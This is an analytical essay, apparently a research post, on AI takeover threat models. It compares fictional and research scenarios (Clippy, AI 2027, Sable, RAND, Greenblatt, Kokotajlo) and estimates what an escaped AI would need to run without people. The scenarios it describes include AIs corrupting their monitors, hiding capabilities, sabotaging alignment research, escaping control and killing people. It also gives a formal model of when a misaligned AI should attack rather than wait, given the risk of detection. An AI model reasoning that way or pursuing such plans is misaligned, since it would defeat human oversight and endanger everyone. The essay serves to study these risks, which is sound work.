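Readers also questioned the parts of the story that take place inside computers. An anonymous cryptography researcher said that no real system of the kind Clippy robs would have the flaw it finds, because the arithmetic behind that flaw would make the system far too slow to use. Gwern answered that cryptocurrency projects make absurd mistakes all the time. The objection matters little to the plot, which would work with any other large theft.

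The same researcher's second objection is more serious. A training run uses chips that sit close together and exchange data extremely fast, while Clippy's devices are scattered over the internet. The researcher thought it absurd that Clippy could come within a factor of 100,000 of its original performance on such a network. A slowdown of that size would cancel Clippy's whole advantage in computing over HQU's run, which is also about 100,000-fold. Gwern replied that computers can do much of the work separately, and that volunteers who had trained small models over the internet had lost only about a factor of five. A loss of that size would leave Clippy with about 20,000 times the original computing, but a very large model might lose more because its parts have to exchange far more data. Gwern also replied that Clippy could take over a supercomputer, which it does on Tuesday.

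A billion devices is also a generous assumption. Gwern gives graphics chips as an example of what Clippy looks for and says over 100 million are made a year. At 100 million a year, a billion chips would be ten years' output, and all of them would have to be still working, online and running the faulty software. Clippy must therefore also be using many weaker machines, such as phones, which makes the slowdown worse.

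Some readers found Clippy's motives implausible. One asked why training would produce an AI that calculates its expected future reward, when training only reinforces actions that earned reward in the past. Another asked why HQU couldn't just as easily read about a friendly AI and decide that it was one of those. A third, who knew many of the papers that Gwern cites, couldn't work out how HQU's training fit together, or whether the system would remember anything from one task to the next. These objections matter more to whether Clippy would try to take over than to what it would need to succeed.

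### What has dated since 2022

Gwern's AI comes from an evolutionary search, in which a program starts with basic mathematical operations, tries random changes and keeps what works. Since Gwern wrote the story, developers have built their strongest systems mainly by training very large language models on text and then rewarding them for completing tasks. *AI 2027* and Clymer's story, both from 2025, therefore begin with a leading company's most advanced model rather than one researcher's overnight experiment. Many more people watch such a model, but it also starts with far more computing power and trust.

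HQU also learns continuously, so what it concludes during one task changes its network for every later task. This is how the idea of being Clippy takes hold. Language models released since the story came out mostly keep their networks fixed while people use them, and carry information forward in written notes or stored conversations. An idea could still spread through these records, but people could read them.

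The story's regulatory threshold of 50,000 petaflop-days, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, looks low today. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, more than twice as much.

Live internet access, by contrast, has become more plausible since 2022, when Gwern had to explain why a company would let an unfinished model use real websites. This access is the only thing people grant Clippy, and he presented it as the careless step that made everything else possible. Companies now sell agents that browse the web and operate computers for their customers, and some agents have already left the test environments that were supposed to hold them.

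## What an AI needs to keep running without people

Self-sufficiency, which includes repairing and replacing hardware, is much harder for an AI than surviving as software. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that an early model, Agent-2, might be able to escape, hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Those servers would still depend on a power company and a repair crew. In Gwern's story, Clippy launches its missiles within a month of escaping, but Gwern never shows who supplies its computers with electricity and spare parts afterwards.

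Some of these supplies would run out within days, and others would last for years. The table gives rough engineering estimates for typical equipment, but actual times vary a lot between sites.

| Dependency | How long it lasts unattended | Labour it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Hours to weeks | Grid operators, fuel suppliers, line crews |
| Backup diesel | One to four days | Tanker drivers, mechanics |
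| Solar panels and batteries on site | Around ten years, with falling output | Electricians to replace worn parts |
| Cooling | Minutes without power, perhaps months with it | Plumbers, technicians, waterworks staff |
| Servers and networks | Years, with more and more gaps | Technicians who swap parts |
| Replacement chips | As long as the stock of spares | Chip plants and their suppliers |

### Power, cooling, repair and chips

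Electricity would probably fail first. A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, and a fault in one place can shut down power stations elsewhere. An AI that had seized the control software could do the operators' job, but it couldn't lift a fallen line or replace a burnt-out transformer. Most gas power stations burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline. Coal stations often keep a month or two of coal on site, but they need people to maintain the machinery that moves and burns it. Nuclear reactors can run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but their safety systems may shut them down when the grid fails.

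When a data centre loses grid power, it runs on batteries for a few minutes and then on diesel generators. After a few days, somebody has to deliver more diesel.

An AI that prepared in advance could do much better with solar panels, which need no fuel and lose only about half a percent of their output a year. Running 7,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI systems run on, would take about ten megawatts if each used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. If the panels averaged a fifth of their peak output, the site would need about 50 megawatts of peak capacity, plus batteries for the night. Developers already build solar farms many times larger. The batteries, and the inverters that convert the panels' current, often wear out after ten to 15 years, so once somebody had built the site, a small AI could have power for about a decade.

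Cooling stops when the power fails, because pumps and fans are electric. Densely packed AI servers can overheat within minutes, although they normally shut down before the heat ruins them. Some sites evaporate water to remove heat, so they need a working water supply. Sealed cooling loops use much less water, but their pumps wear out and their filters clog. An AI could make its cooling last longer by switching off most of its chips, but it would think more slowly or run fewer copies of itself.

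Computers can go a long time without repair if they have power and cooling. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of more than 800 servers off Scotland's Orkney islands and left it there for two years. The servers failed at an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. Microsoft's engineers thought the dry nitrogen in the container had helped, as had the absence of people bumping into things. But these were ordinary servers, which run cooler than AI accelerators, and a cable from the shore supplied their power.

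Replacement chips are the hardest item on the list to make. ASML, a Dutch company with more than 40,000 employees, is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Most of those chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which employs more than 80,000 people. Both companies rely on many suppliers of lenses, lasers, gases and very pure chemicals. The plants would stop almost at once without staff, but an AI with a good stock of spare chips might not need new ones for years.

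### Half the chips in seven years

Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models gives a starting point for estimating how fast accelerators fail. Over 54 days, faulty accelerators interrupted a training run on 16,384 chips 148 times, and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. That is about one fault for every 74 chips, or an annual rate of about 9%.

If 9% of the remaining accelerators fail every year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is 0.91^*t*. Half have failed after a little over seven years, and 90% after about 24.

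The true rate could be higher or lower. Some of Meta's faults may have needed only a restart, and its chips were under heavy load, so a careful AI might lose fewer. But old chips fail more often than new ones, and Meta had staff to maintain the equipment around them. Losing half the chips would take 15 years at half the failure rate and three and a half years at twice the rate.

A dead chip can also put healthy ones out of use. Meta's servers held eight accelerator chips each, and if one failure disabled a whole server, half the servers would be out of use in 11 months. An AI could avoid most of that loss with software that works around dead chips. But a dead network switch can cut off many healthy chips at once, and replacing it would take physical work.

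If robots or people could swap parts, the AI wouldn't need a chip plant for a long time. If 9% of its 7,000 accelerators failed each year, it would need 630 spares a year, or 12,600 over 20 years, assuming the spares didn't deteriorate in storage. Meta used more accelerators than that in a single training run.

In its first years without people, an AI's survival depends mainly on power and on something that can do repairs. Without grid power, a data centre with two days of diesel would lose power after two days, while half its accelerators would take more than five years to wear out.

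### Ten doublings

Stockpiles eventually run out, so an AI that wants to last indefinitely has to build an industry. As an invented example, suppose it starts with 10,000 robots and needs 10 million to run the mines, power stations and factories that support it. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, which would take about ten years if the number of robots doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months.

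At the failure rate above, 79% of the original accelerators would still be working after two and a half years and 39% after ten. In either case, the AI could probably rely on them throughout the rebuilding, as long as it kept the power on.

The robots also have to build new ones faster than old ones wear out. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, put this condition into a formula for a hypothetical future in which humanoid robots help to make more humanoids. Their "production–feedback number" is

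*P* = (*r* ÷ *δ*) × e^(*Ka*)

Here *r* is the number of new robots that each robot makes per year when the population is small, and *δ* is the share of robots that retire each year. The population, *a*, is in billions, and *K* measures how much more productive each robot becomes as the population grows. The robots can sustain their own growth only if *P* is greater than 1. For a few thousand robots the last factor is close to 1, so *r* only has to exceed *δ*.

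If a fifth of the robots wear out each year, 10,000 robots have to make 2,000 a year to keep their numbers steady. For the population to double in a year, each robot has to make new ones at a rate of about 0.9 a year. Doubling in three months requires a rate of about three a year. Zaccone and his co-authors had no data from which to estimate *r*, because no robot population yet reproduces itself. They found that the date at which humanoids might outnumber people depends heavily on the scenario, while the threshold is less sensitive to it.

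A single production rate also doesn't account for the many different parts in a robot. If the robots can make limbs and motors but not computer chips, *r* drops to zero when the imported chips run out. An AI that makes 90% of its own parts can grow quickly while people sell it the other 10%, then stop growing if those people die.

### How fast could industry copy itself?

The research group Forethought calls very rapid growth of this kind an "industrial explosion". Its essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the speed from the return on investing in robots. If a robot earns back its cost within months, its owner can then buy a second, so the number of robots could double within months from their earnings alone. Outside investment could speed up growth further, until the market was saturated or the factories couldn't keep up. For the longer run, the essay considers robots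 that copy themselves as fast as fruit flies, and notes that duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours. Gwern's nanomachines are at the fast end of this range.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the job of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock.

These calculations depend on human wages, customers and investors. They can describe a boom in which people take part, whether or not an AI is secretly directing it. They are much less useful for an AI that has killed everyone, because it has no wage bill to cut and nobody to borrow from. It can expand only as fast as its machines can make more machines.

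Binder's main estimate addresses this physical limit. He uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the equipment and buildings each industry needs. John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow when it reinvests everything. For a simple example, suppose that machines worth $100 make new machines at a rate of $69 a year, beyond what is needed to replace worn-out equipment and the materials consumed. If the new machines start work immediately, the total doubles in a year.

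Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its output about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Wassily Leontief, who invented the method Binder uses, projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting a familiar economy full of human workers, so his success is weaker evidence that the method works for a fully automated one.

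Binder also models the start of the boom, when few automated factories exist. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation needs so much equipment that it would take about four years to double, and another two to double again. So electricity would limit the early stages of growth as well as the AI's survival.

He doesn't expect minerals to be a major obstacle, since mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. At that rate, the ten doublings would take 20 years. Only 15% of the original accelerators would still be working by then, so the stock of spares would matter a great deal.

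One objection to such estimates is that some jobs may be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour, and by then engineers would probably have automated the rest. This is a good answer for an economy with people in it, but if an AI had killed them, nobody would do the twentieth task, and everything that depended on it would stop. An AI can therefore be ready to start an industrial explosion long before it can run without people.

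Binder's estimate is also hard to apply to a small group of robots, because it describes a whole national economy in which every industry can supply the others. Dividing 10,000 robots among his 402 industries would leave only about 25 for each. A small base could manage with fewer kinds of product, or strip parts from abandoned factories, but it would be less efficient and probably grow more slowly at first.

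*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) raises a different doubt about whether there would be enough computing power to control the robots. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as handling objects, are often very hard for machines. In the paper's illustrative example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. AI can do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years but can't do the physical work until about year 92.

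Those dates assume that computing power grows by only about 22% a year. If it doubled every year, the physical work would become possible after about 27 years. The assumed requirement also looks high, since controlling one robot working at human speed would take roughly 280 accelerators like those Meta used. Robots that fold laundry today use far less computing power, but repairing a turbine is harder, and nobody knows how much a robot would need to do it well.

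Binder expects that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots. He points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades, including surgery and underwater construction, which suggests that the machinery is already good enough and only the control is missing. If he is right, robots could become useful soon after AI matches people at office work, though the factories would still take years to build.

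### The robots that exist

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026). They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, but the total grew by only 9%, or about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 older robots must have gone out of service.

Most industrial robots are stationary arms that repeat a programmed movement. They could make parts for other robots, but they couldn't go to a substation and repair it. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

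Humanoids could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people, but there are far fewer of them. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations worldwide in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports the firm's latest count of more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026. That is a little over 4,000 a month, compared with a million robots of all kinds a month in *AI 2027*.

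Other trackers give different shipment totals for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 humanoids, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100. They seem to disagree more about what the robots do. Counterpoint puts 13% of them in manufacturing and 5% in logistics, with more than 60% used for entertainment, research and producing training data. TechNode reports that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, but commercial uses might include greeting customers in a shop.

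Much of the recent growth in humanoid robots comes from work with visitors and customers. AgiBot, the largest maker in the third quarter, expects to have about 1,000 humanoids in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. A Counterpoint analyst told IT Home that factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids could do useful work.

If an AI seized every humanoid in these Counterpoint totals, it would have about 54,000, roughly two and a half doublings ahead of the example. But few of them have done the kind of repair work it would need. That could change as robots spread. RAND, an American research institute, warns in a paper on robotics and AI that a software update might one day give a hostile AI control of millions of robots. Such an AI could get its first repair crew by seizing access to existing robots instead of building them.

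### RAND's four requirements

Another RAND team assumed that an AI wanted to kill every human being and studied whether it could. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

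Some researchers have concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

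The climate route used industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes would make the planet uninhabitable. That is less than the amount of plastic people make each year, but the AI would have to get the gases made without anyone realising what they were for.

The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people. The physical systems could be launch systems or chemical plants, which an AI might seize, receive from people or build.

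The last requirement matters because the first attack would leave survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes a RAND scenario in which an AI uses drones to spray a virus on people. The researchers expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would stop working before finding the last isolated groups. To find them, it would need either human helpers or robots that could do many kinds of work.

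This objection is strong against an AI that attacks while it depends on ordinary data centres and the public grid, but weaker against one that has prepared. A site with its own solar power, a store of spare parts and a few capable robots might run for a decade, which could be long enough to hunt for survivors. To cause extinction, an AI only has to outlast the people it is trying to kill, which doesn't require full self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense. An AI that didn't care about its own future could accept breaking down afterwards.

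### Keeping people as workers

The RAND team studied extinction, so its four requirements don't apply to every takeover. An AI that rules people instead of killing them can let them run the power stations and chip plants.

| What happens to people | Who supplies power and repairs | Where new chips come from | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people keep working | Existing staff | Existing plants | None |
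| A small workforce remains | Workers at a few chosen sites | Spares, until people or robots can restart production | Few at first |
| Everyone dies | Robots | Spares, then plants that robots run | Eventually enough for the whole supply chain |

The first case needs the least machinery, but the AI would need enough control over the workers to stop them from switching it off together, since the electricians who maintain its power supply would know how to cut it.

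A small human workforce is easier for an AI to watch but can do less. Clymer's U3 relies on human collaborators after the collapse. A few hundred people might keep a solar-powered data centre running, but they couldn't replace the workforces of ASML, TSMC and their suppliers. If the AI kills most people before robots can do that work, it has to rebuild the chip industry before its spares run out.

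*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Once it ruled a population, it could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a pretext. It could take its time, because people who had lost control would probably not get it back. This avoids RAND's maintenance problem, since people would keep the machines running until robots could replace them. The argument doesn't explain how the AI would gain control, which is the hardest part of the plan. The AI would also still need robots before it killed its last workers.

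Binder argues that human rulers have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. He fears that full automation would remove that power. An AI that depended on human workers would likewise have a practical reason to keep them fed and healthy, and would lose that reason as robots took over their jobs.

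## Why some stories strike early and others wait

An AI has a reason not to attack people while it still relies on them to run its power stations. More robots, weapons and trust would also make an attack more likely to succeed. But while the AI waits, people might find out what it wants and retrain it, its developer might replace it with a newer model that has different goals, or another AI might take over first.

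In a February 2025 interview, *the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, said he thought an AI's strongest reasons to strike early would be fear of other AIs, fear that humans would get organised, and impatience. Humans might get organised because something had scared them, or because AI systems had already done enough safety research for them.

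### When waiting pays

A simple model shows how an AI might weigh these risks. Suppose that an attack at time *t* succeeds with probability *p*(*t*), and that people catch the AI at a constant rate *h* while it waits. "Catching" here includes anything that ends the AI's chances, such as retraining or the victory of a rival. The AI is still free at time *t* with probability e^(−*ht*), so if it plans to attack then, its overall chance of taking over is

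*V*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) × e^(−*ht*)

This chance keeps rising as long as *p*′(*t*) ÷ *p*(*t*) is greater than *h*, where *p*′(*t*) is how fast *p* is increasing. So the AI should wait while its chance of success grows proportionally faster than the rate at which people would catch it.

For example, suppose that waiting a year would raise the AI's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6. If people catch it during that year with probability *c*, waiting gives it a chance of 0.6 × (1 − *c*), which is better than 0.2 as long as *c* is below two thirds. An AI with poor odds can therefore have good reason to wait even when the risk of discovery is high.

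It becomes less willing to accept that risk as its odds improve, because it has less left to gain. The table extends the example with invented figures, in which the chance of success reaches 95% after four years.

| Years waited | Chance that an attack succeeds | The AI should attack now if its chance of discovery in the next year is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 67% |
| 1 | 60% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 11% |
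| 3 | 90% | 5% |

If people have a 10% chance of catching this AI each year, it does best to attack after three years, and its overall chance of taking over is 66%. If they have a 30% chance, it does best to attack after one year, and its overall chance falls to 42%. At 70%, it does best to attack immediately, and its chance is 20%. Better detection therefore makes an early attack more likely but a takeover less likely. Failed attacks could still kill a lot of people.

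An AI's odds of success, *p*, can also fall if defences improve faster than the AI does. Waiting is then a mistake even if nobody is looking for misaligned systems. Greenblatt hopes that developers can put AIs in this position. The AIs would then have to act early, when people might catch them and learn from the attempt, or go on doing useful work until it was too late to rebel. But he doubts that catching one would convince everybody, because people might blame an escape attempt on one company's odd training methods. He also worries that a warning incident would not bring a strong response unless it caused massive damage or deaths.

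Integration affects *h* as well as *p*. An AI that guards its developer's network can hide its own activity, and Greenblatt expects that an AI doing most of a company's work could use many of the company's computers without being monitored. Agent-5, which delays its coup in *AI 2027*, has already corrupted the system meant to monitor it. With *h* close to zero, even a tiny improvement in its odds is worth waiting for. The same reasoning explains why Consensus-1 keeps building after everyone knows it could win. The effect of secret factories is less certain, because they make an attack stronger but also give inspectors something to find.

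### What the model leaves out

In the model, a takeover next year is worth as much to the AI as one today. If an AI cared only half as much about success a year later, the two-thirds threshold in the first example would drop to one third. Greenblatt calls this preference for earlier success "impatience", and it could make an AI attack early even when it had little to fear from people.

The model also treats every outcome short of takeover as worthless. Suppose that people who catch the AI leave it with something worth a tenth as much as a takeover, perhaps by storing it instead of deleting it, while a failed attack leaves it with nothing. The threshold then rises from 67% to 80%, because the AI loses less by waiting and being caught. People could also offer the AI a deal. If it cares only about its average result, it should accept any deal worth more to it than its best chance of taking over.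 In the longer example, the deal would have to be worth 66% as much as a takeover if people had a 10% chance of catching the AI each year, but only 20% if they had a 70% chance. Better detection therefore lets people offer less, provided that the AI believes they will keep their side of the deal.

If there are several AIs, how risky it is for each one to wait depends on what the others plan. An AI that expects a rival to attack next year has a reason to attack this year. If the rival realises this, it has a reason to attack even sooner. They can avoid this race by joining forces, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.

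The model also assumes that the AI knows its odds. Clippy chooses speed because it overestimates the danger that somebody has noticed its escape.

### Why the four stories differ

| AI | Ability when it could first act | Fear of discovery | Rivals | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 | Far beyond the best humans | Low, since it has corrupted its monitors | A Chinese AI that becomes its ally | Waits for years |
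| Christiano's influence-seeking systems | Limited alone, overwhelming together | High for any system that rebels alone | Many systems that might join in or resist | Wait until others might rebel too |
| U3 | Far beyond the best humans | Low at its developer, higher abroad | Whatever competing companies and countries build | Attacks within two years |
| Clippy | A superb hacker, but not yet superhuman at everything | High, though nobody is looking | LevAIthan and other companies' systems | Acts within days |

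Capability alone does not explain the timing. Agent-5 and U3 are both superhuman, but only Agent-5 waits for the robot economy. Greater capability makes an immediate attack more likely to succeed, so there is less to gain from waiting, but it also makes the AI better at hiding while it waits.

Fear of discovery explains the contrast between Agent-5 and Clippy. U3's timing is harder to explain, because it controls the systems at home that would reveal it and has copies abroad as insurance. One reason for it to hurry is that another company or country could soon have a superintelligence too. U3 also improves its odds by weakening humanity first, so it has less to gain from waiting.

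In Part II of Christiano's 2019 post, each AI system has almost no chance of a successful takeover until enough others are ready to act. Its chances then rise sharply when a war or disaster gives them all the same opportunity. A system that holds back at that moment could end up on the losing side. This fits Christiano's reply to Shulman that failure would come before robot armies could defeat a united humanity.

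### Would economic growth give a warning?

If AIs waited until they ran much of the economy, people might see the change in growth figures. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that the point of no return could come years before growth speeds up. It objected to the common practice of measuring AI progress by economic growth. Cotra had described transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, and Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one.

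According to Kokotajlo, AI progress would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but each would need particular abilities and follow after its own delay. Nobody had shown that the abilities or the delays were the same, so he thought anyone who expected both at about the same time needed to explain why.

*Against GDP as a metric* gives several reasons why an AI takeover might come before faster economic growth. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still direct a political faction. Speeding up the whole economy requires companies to design products, test them and build factories. Conquest can be quicker. Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Regulation might hold back commercial uses until an AI was powerful enough to get around the rules, a possibility Kokotajlo credited to Yudkowsky. Rival superpowers might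 also keep their best AI research to themselves.

He also thought that a misaligned AI might only have to neutralise its opposition, not defeat an army. In 2020 he described that opposition as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts about the danger. The AI could persuade powerful people that its safety training had worked, and plenty of respected humans would probably already be saying so.

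This part of the argument depends on Kokotajlo's broad definition of the point of no return. If that point comes only when humans can no longer regain control, silencing a few critics would not be enough to reach it. A government that had ignored the critics could still change its mind and send soldiers to a data centre. The AI would have to keep officials convinced until it had some other protection.

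Growth figures might miss a dangerous build-up. Suppose that factories under AI control produce 0.1% of world output and double their production every year. They would add about 0.1 percentage points to world growth in the first year and 0.8 in the fourth, both within the normal variation from year to year. By the end of the fourth year they would be producing about 1.6% of today's world output, compared with the roughly 2.5% that the world spends on its armed forces. Satellite pictures or electricity records would probably reveal such factories long before growth figures did.

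Kokotajlo supported his case with the history of European empires. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A reader commenting on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already speeding up by 1700 and that figures for individual countries would be more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries were a better guide, but thought most of his points still held. He also warned readers not to rely heavily on the analogy. One weakness is that the conquerors had their own ships, food and weapons, while an AI would start on computers that other people own and repair.

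The best argument against Kokotajlo came from Christiano, who still expected economic growth to speed up before the point of no return. In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reported Christiano's view that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could use each generation to speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one arrived. If so, weaker AIs would already have obviously changed the economy by the time any AI could take over. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not significantly change his mind. He still believed that most of the risk came from cases in which the point of no return comes first.

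The disagreement is partly about speed. Christiano is probably right if useful AI arrives ten years before AI that could take over, because companies would have time to build factories and sell products. With a gap of one year, most of the factories wouldn't be ready. Kokotajlo called his view a "strong opinion, lightly held" and accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth speeds up.

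Even if the point of no return comes before the robot economy, as Kokotajlo's essay suggested, a takeover may still need some integration. An AI that secretly runs a political faction has usually gained that control because politicians listen to it. In *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, the point of no return does come before the robot economy, but only after senior officials have started relying on Agent-5's advice.

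### Karnofsky: a revolt, or a spark

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a takeover does not require superintelligence. He imagined an AI with the skills of a remote worker, and assumed that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 5% of the world's working-age population, before the AIs earn any money to rent more computers.

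These numbers depend on a rough forecast of the cost of human-level AI, and copies in a data centre can't hold a rifle or repair a cable. But Karnofsky's argument requires only a great many cooperating copies. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

By default, he expected a lot of integration before any takeover attempt. Companies would use AIs throughout the economy because it was profitable, and might put them in charge of robots and weapons. The AIs would mostly behave well while they waited for a chance to act together, much as people in a country heading for revolution usually avoid hopeless attacks on the government.

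The AIs would still need somewhere safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters". Human allies could own the property, so the authorities might see nothing unusual. With enough allies and weapons there, governments might be as reluctant to attack the AIs as they are to attack many small countries today. The timing model leaves out partial successes like this, in which the AIs take a moderate risk to set up a headquarters and can then wait more safely.

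Karnofsky also considered a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a small share of the available computers. He thought this was in many ways more dangerous, and described it with Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find some human helpers and earn money to rent more servers. To outsiders, the operation might look like a trading firm. Few other AIs would be competing with it for computers.

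So people might avoid integration and still be in danger if anybody could rent large amounts of computing power. This second route works even if people give the AI almost no access, but like Clippy's, it needs a well-connected world. It also depends on nobody noticing. A society cautious enough to restrict human-level AI might well check who was renting thousands of servers, which would make it much riskier for the AI to grow quietly.

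### Sable: integration after the attack

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell the story of an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to solve mathematical problems. Sable's thinking changes so much during the night that the company's safety systems no longer recognise dangerous thoughts.

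Sable holds back from the start. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage from the book in which Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but doesn't because this "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". It instead solves a few easier problems in a way that leads Galvanic's next round of training to reinforce Sable's plans. Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers.

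Sable steals a copy of itself and gets control of 2,000 chips outside the company. It also replaces the smaller model that Galvanic plans to sell to the public with one of its own design, and copies of that model spend two months collecting money and influence. This commercial release is the main integration before the attack. Sable places some robots in a remote barn, but it has nothing close to an industrial base.

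After another three months, Sable's main worry is that somebody else will build a competing AI. It sabotages rival companies but can't reach some military laboratories, whose networks have no outside connection. In the model, *h* has risen because of these rivals, even though people suspect nothing. But Sable can't kill everyone yet, because it still needs people to maintain its computers.

Sable releases a virus that seems mild at first but later causes cancer. Patients need individual treatments, which its public version can design, so people devote every available chip to running it. Within six months a tenth of humanity has died, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers. So many workers are missing that nobody resists automation any more, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace them.

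Sable's attack reverses the usual order, because it leads people to hand over more of the economy. It also removes some of the people who might have built a rival, and there is no open conflict because humanity thinks Sable is helping. Sable attacks to make further waiting safer, which the timing model can't represent because it treats an attack as a single gamble that ends the waiting.

About three years after its training, Sable learns to redesign itself without changing its goals. It then becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology in about a week. That schedule raises the same doubts about chemistry as Clippy's. But Sable already has robots and infrastructure that it runs alongside the surviving humans, so it depends less on nanotechnology to keep its computers working.

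Yudkowsky and Soares did not think an AI would necessarily need all this. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path among the plausible ones. The story could have gone straight from the first night to superintelligence. Another page, *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, argues that an AI could use human computers, robots and laboratories until it had built something better. On this view, an AI can become self-sufficient after it starts a takeover, as Sable does.

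*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* concedes that better security might lock down the internet and DNA laboratories, but argues that a superintelligence would find some other way to act, such as founding a religion. That may be true in the long run, but delay matters to an AI worried about rivals. If the only route left takes ten years, another AI or a suspicious government has ten years to stop it.

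### Greenblatt's routes

The title of the interview promises four ways to take over, but Greenblatt described five.

| Route | Integration that comes first | Ability the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful new technology, such as nanotechnology | Use of the developer's computers, and some access to laboratories | Far beyond human |
| Manipulation | Contact with the people it wants to influence | Superhuman persuasion or strategy |
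| A separate industrial base, then an attack on humanity | Robots or human helpers outside normal society | Perhaps about human, but fast and very well coordinated |
| People hand over everything | Industry, robots and armies | Enough to keep people believing that all is well |
| A sudden robot coup | Large autonomous armies | Perhaps not much beyond human |

He thought the handover was perhaps the most plausible story. The AIs would sabotage alignment research but otherwise behave well, while people enjoyed new medicines and rapid industrial growth. The AIs would take control openly only if humans got in their way, which might not happen until the AIs had overwhelming power, or might never happen.

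An AI with less integration generally needs more ability, but the separate industrial base is an exception because this route requires less intelligence and more self-sufficiency. It resembles the last part of U3's plan, and Greenblatt thought it seemed technically feasible. But he wondered whether the AI would "screw itself over" by killing the people who kept everything running. He had not worked out how quickly it could get enough robots, or how many would survive the fighting.

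A robot coup might come sooner than generals expected, because the AIs could use cyberattacks to disrupt the human response and win while their army still looked weaker than the human one. Off switches would help only if they worked under attack. Greenblatt pointed out that people would have to be able to trigger the switch from a distance, without a clever AI being able to tamper with it or block the signal.

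### What researchers thought in 2020

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and then give a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios".

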